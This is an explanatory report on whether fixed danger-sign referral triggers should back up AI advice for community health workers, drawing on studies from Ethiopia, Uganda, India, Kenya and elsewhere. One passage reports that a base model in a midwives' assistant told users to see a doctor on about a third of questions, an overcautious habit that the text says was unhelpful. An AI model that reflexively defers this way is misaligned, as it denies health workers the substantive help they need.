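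A dose limit won't stop a child from getting a correct dose of a drug they don't need. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a phone without an internet connection. Ren rejected a small model for the assistant, although it was the more helpful of two candidates, because the model made dangerous errors. These were largely doses wrong by a factor of about ten, drugs that the patient should not have, and unsafe management. A dose limit would stop most of the dose errors. Stopping the unsuitable drugs takes a list of which drugs to avoid in pregnancy or with other conditions, and simple rules mostly can't catch unsafe management. Ren's evidence comes from benchmarks, not clinics, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many of a model's wrong doses a fixed limit stops when community health workers use the model.

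### An invented example with 1,000 children

Suppose that 1,000 sick children visit community health workers, and 30 of them are severely ill. A referral rule with 90% sensitivity refers 90% of the severely ill children, or 27. If the rule also has 90% specificity, it refers 10% of the other 970 children, or 97. About one in five of the 124 children referred is severely ill.

This assumes that the workers always look for the signs. If they fail to look in 30% of the severe cases, they check only 21 of the 30 children, and the rule finds about 19. Raising the rule's sensitivity to 95% would then find only one more child, while getting the workers to look every time would find eight more.

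### How well workers find danger signs and act on them

The invented 30% may be optimistic. For *Integrated Community Case Management of Childhood Illness in Ethiopia* (2014), Miller, Amouzou and colleagues had data collectors watch health extension workers' consultations and then re-examine the children. The workers managed 64% of all the children correctly, but only 34% of those with severe illness. Nearly all the workers had received training and supervision.

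Some of the failures come from skipped examinations. According to *Health Extension Workers' diagnostic accuracy for common childhood illnesses*, Ethiopian workers did not count the breathing rate in a quarter of sick children, although the caregivers had reported breathing problems. The workers identified about six in ten respiratory infections and four in ten cases of malnutrition. A form can require a breathing rate, but a worker who would have skipped the count may enter a plausible number instead.

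Workers sometimes record a danger sign but don't refer the child. *Management of children with danger signs in integrated community case management care* examined the records of 229 young children in rural Uganda who had a danger sign noted between 2014 and 2018. Workers referred 78% of them, leaving about 50 without a referral. A mandatory referral trigger would most directly help these children. The records can't include children whose danger signs nobody noticed, so 78% overstates how often severely ill children were referred. *Community Health Workers and Stand-Alone or Integrated Case Management of Malaria*, a review of malaria programmes, includes three studies that reported how many severe cases workers correctly referred, with rates from 29% to 70%.

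If we apply the Ugandan rate to the invented example, workers find 19 of the 30 severely ill children and would refer about 15 of them without a trigger. With the trigger, they also refer the other four. Another eight children remain at home because nobody looked for their signs.

Better tools and training can help workers check for danger signs more thoroughly, though many checks remain incomplete. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, *Testing a simplified tool and training package* compared community health workers who had received simplified materials and training with others who had not. Workers with the new materials checked all the relevant danger signs in 63% of children, against 26% for the others. Among children who had a danger sign, they correctly referred 20 of 23, against 7 of 14. The study did not assign workers to the groups at random, and very few children had danger signs.

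After 36 days of training, community health workers in Bangladesh who visited newborns at home did well at using a six-sign rule to identify babies who needed referral. *Training programs to improve identification of sick newborns and care-seeking* reports 81% sensitivity and 96% specificity, judged against a physician's assessment. In another Bangladeshi study, workers recognised very severe disease with 73% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

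Putting the rules on a screen probably helps, though the evidence on danger signs is thin. In a trial in Burkina Faso, *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI*, health workers with a digital version of the standard protocol for childhood illness identified 12 of 16 children with danger signs, while those without it identified 14 of 25. That difference could easily be due to chance. The workers with the digital version also classified children's illnesses correctly more often (79% against 73%), and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. None of these studies tested what happens when a worker also has a language model's advice on the screen.

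### Families who do not make the journey

A referral protects the child only if the family follows it. In the review of malaria programmes, the median completion rate across six studies was 67%. At that rate, about 13 of the 19 severely ill children in the example would reach a health facility.

Severely ill children may complete referral at a higher rate than the median. In a Sierra Leone study included in the review, about 90% of patients with severe malaria completed their referral, compared with 1% of those whose malaria test was negative. Families seem to judge for themselves whether the trip is worth making, which works well when a child is obviously very ill but less well when a girl has a convulsion in the morning and is sitting up by noon.

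Distance and money also affect whether families complete a referral. In an urban settlement in South Africa, 95% of the mothers interviewed had taken their babies to a facility after a referral, according to *Assessment of the uptake of neonatal and young infant referrals*. The figure was 87% when mothers who denied receiving a referral were included. In Uganda, *Estimating the cost of referral and willingness to pay for referral* found that fewer than half of referred children completed the journey. Most of the other families treated the child at home or went to drug shops and private clinics.

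The Ugandan children who had received a first treatment from the worker were less likely to complete the referral. A dose before the journey can be important, but the child may then look better for a few hours, and the parents may decide to stay home. A trigger could therefore schedule a follow-up as well as a referral, so the worker calls or visits the next day to ask whether the family went.

### Language-model tools with fixed rules

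The closest existing system to the trigger described above supports nurses in India. Noora Health, a non-profit, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month from patients and families over WhatsApp. In its first system, a language model decided which messages were emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which the model only translates the message and picks out symptoms and details about the patient. Fixed code then applies 231 rules written by clinicians. Under these rules, a seizure is always an emergency, but a baby moving less in the womb is an emergency only after the first three months of pregnancy.

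Jagga and colleagues tested four versions of the system on 427 real messages, including 147 emergencies. The counts of missed emergencies below are calculated from the reported rates.

| Version | Emergencies flagged | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides, with a simple list of danger signs | 56.5% | 64 |
| Model decides, with the clinicians' rules | 83.7% | 24 |
| Model extracts symptoms and patient details, code decides | 81.0% | 28 |
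| Model extracts symptoms only, code decides | 81.0% | 28 |

Most of the improvement came from writing better rules. The system did not find more emergencies when code applied the rules than when the model did, and the small differences among the last three versions could be due to chance. The advantage of using code is that clinicians can trace a mistake to a particular step and correct it. They have added 48 rules since the system went live.

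Missing nearly one emergency in five is a lot for a safety system. Some of those misses presumably occurred because the model did not extract the symptom, so the rule never applied. If the worker answers each question directly on a form, the model does not need to extract symptoms. The emergency labels were also open to argument, because the two clinicians who labelled the messages agreed on only 83% of them.

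In live use, the system has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% as emergencies. Jagga and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 17.8% and no increase in missed emergencies. Both results depend on nurses correcting the system as they work, sometimes under time pressure. An emergency that neither the system nor the nurse recognised would not be counted as missed. Nurses can override a flag, so a flag does not force a referral.

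A second Indian system, a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers, combines fixed triggers with other checks. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026, *MATRI*) tested it on questions in three languages, based on 150 invented patients. It escalated 239 of the 270 questions that needed care (88.5%) and raised false alarms on 24 of the other 180 (13.3%). It escalated 97% of immediate emergencies and 80% of problems that needed care the same day.

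The first layer, which applied rules and matched symptoms by meaning before the model answered, made 103 of the 263 escalations, and a check on the model's draft answer made the other 160. Even if all 103 had been correct, the first layer alone would have caught at most 38% of the questions that needed care. Patients typing a sentence or two leave out a lot, so these results are weak evidence about a worker who goes through a full list of questions.

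Relying on the model itself to recommend referral is also risky because a developer can easily change how often it does so. The base model in Ren's assistant recommended seeing a doctor on about a third of questions, which is not much use to a midwife who may be the most senior person in the building. A sensible change to the prompt cut this to about 3%, with almost no increase in unsafe answers. That change would not have affected a convulsion rule in separate code.

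### Red alerts in Nairobi

At Penda Health, which runs the Nairobi clinics described earlier, clinical officers write their own notes and plans and the model checks them, which reverses the usual roles.

The check runs in the background each time the clinician leaves a key field, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell means there is optional advice. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan or keep it.

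*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that, at first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then made the software more reliable, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% for clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% for those who did not. Requiring clinicians to acknowledge alerts therefore had very little effect until managers began to follow up.

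Some of the alerts were wrong. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts in the later randomised trial. The experts considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had ignored the alert in only 232 cases, so they had followed it fully or partly in at least 484 of those 716.

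The earlier study gives another estimate of how often alerts were wrong. Physicians who reviewed the notes found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment alert stayed red and in 34% of those where it ended green. The colour helped predict treatment errors, but about a third of the unresolved red alerts concerned treatment that the physicians considered acceptable. For diagnostic tests, the colours did not predict errors. These rates are rough because the physicians agreed only moderately about what counted as an error.

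One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient vomited everything. The clinician could overrule the alert, but if following the model's advice had been mandatory, the patient would have been given tablets. Mandatory rules are much easier to justify for a short list of established danger signs than for a model's opinion about a whole treatment plan.

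### Overloaded hospitals and long journeys

In the invented example, the rule sent 97 children who were not severely ill to hospital. This number depends mainly on the rule's specificity, because most sick children are not severely ill. The table applies rates from the studies above, and one rate from the WHO guideline, to the same 1,000 children.

| Rule | Severely ill children referred, of 30 | Other children referred, of 970 |
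|---|---|---|
| Invented rule, 90% and 90% | 27 | 97 |
| Six signs in Bangladeshi newborns, 81% and 96% | 24 | 39 |
| Very severe disease in Bangladeshi newborns, 73% and 98% | 22 | 19 |
| Nasal flaring as a sign of low oxygen, 67% and 67% | 20 | 320 |

The studies measured different conditions, so the rows only illustrate the effect of the rates. The last row shows why WHO warns that referring children based on nonspecific signs could send many to hospital unnecessarily and overwhelm the health system. WHO recommends using signs such as nasal flaring only in health facilities that lack an oxygen sensor, not in the community.

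Adding signs to the list out of caution gradually causes the same problem, because each sign adds some false positives. If a list has eleven signs, and each is wrongly positive in only 1% of children who are not severely ill, about 10% of those children will have at least one false positive, assuming the errors are independent. That would produce roughly the 97 unnecessary referrals in the example.

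An unnecessary referral can cost a family a day's wages and a fare it has to borrow. A programme that forces referrals should consider paying for transport, because otherwise the poorest people involved pay for the precaution. Families who have made one pointless trip may also be less willing to make the next.

A remote clinician could prevent some of these journeys. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes an assistant for discharged patients in which hard-coded triggers, such as chest pain or severe bleeding, bypass the model and send the case to a human clinician. For community health workers, it would make sense to divide the list of triggers by urgency. A convulsion or an unconscious child should mean immediate referral, with the phone call made on the way. A patient with a three-week cough can wait for a clinician to call back.

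The clinician's time is limited too. If each of the 124 referrals in the example required a ten-minute call, the calls would take about 21 hours for every 1,000 children. The software also needs a rule for unanswered calls, and the safest rule is to refer the child. A clinician on the phone can ask the worker to count the breaths again more convincingly than any software in this section can, but the clinician still knows only what the worker reports.

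### Workers who stop paying attention

People who see too many warnings stop reading them. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of computer alerts about drug safety. A trigger the worker can't dismiss avoids this problem, but *SimClinician* (2025) notes that such hard stops disrupt work and often lead to unsafe workarounds. It describes a milder option, asking clinicians to briefly justify an override, which has reduced inappropriate prescribing.

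Workers can easily get around a danger-sign form by answering no to every question, but supervisors can watch for this by counting the danger signs each worker records. Under the invented rule, a worker who examines 200 children properly should record a danger sign in about 25 of them. A worker who records none is very unlikely to be checking for them. This monitoring requires no medical judgement from the worker and no output from the model, though it could tempt workers to invent a few danger signs.

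### Conditions that no list covers

A list of triggers can't catch a finding that isn't on it. Most of the American doctors let through the faulty reply about the child with diabetic ketoacidosis. She might have had no danger sign on the community list until she was vomiting everything or hard to wake. Adults and pregnant women need their own lists. Before Penda adopted language models, it used fixed decision trees. Together with other improvements, they raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered only some common conditions and left large gaps in diagnosis and history-taking.

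A language model is most useful in those gaps, because it can respond to combinations of symptoms that no rule mentions. The safe way to use it is to let it add referrals but never cancel them. If the girl's form shows a convulsion, she goes to hospital even if the model's output is reassuring. If the form shows no trigger but the model flags possible ketoacidosis, the worker has to phone a clinician. The Indian chatbot worked somewhat like this, and most of its escalations came from the second check.

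The extra check causes more false alarms, so the programme has to decide how many it can accept. The check also cannot help a child whose symptoms the worker never recorded.
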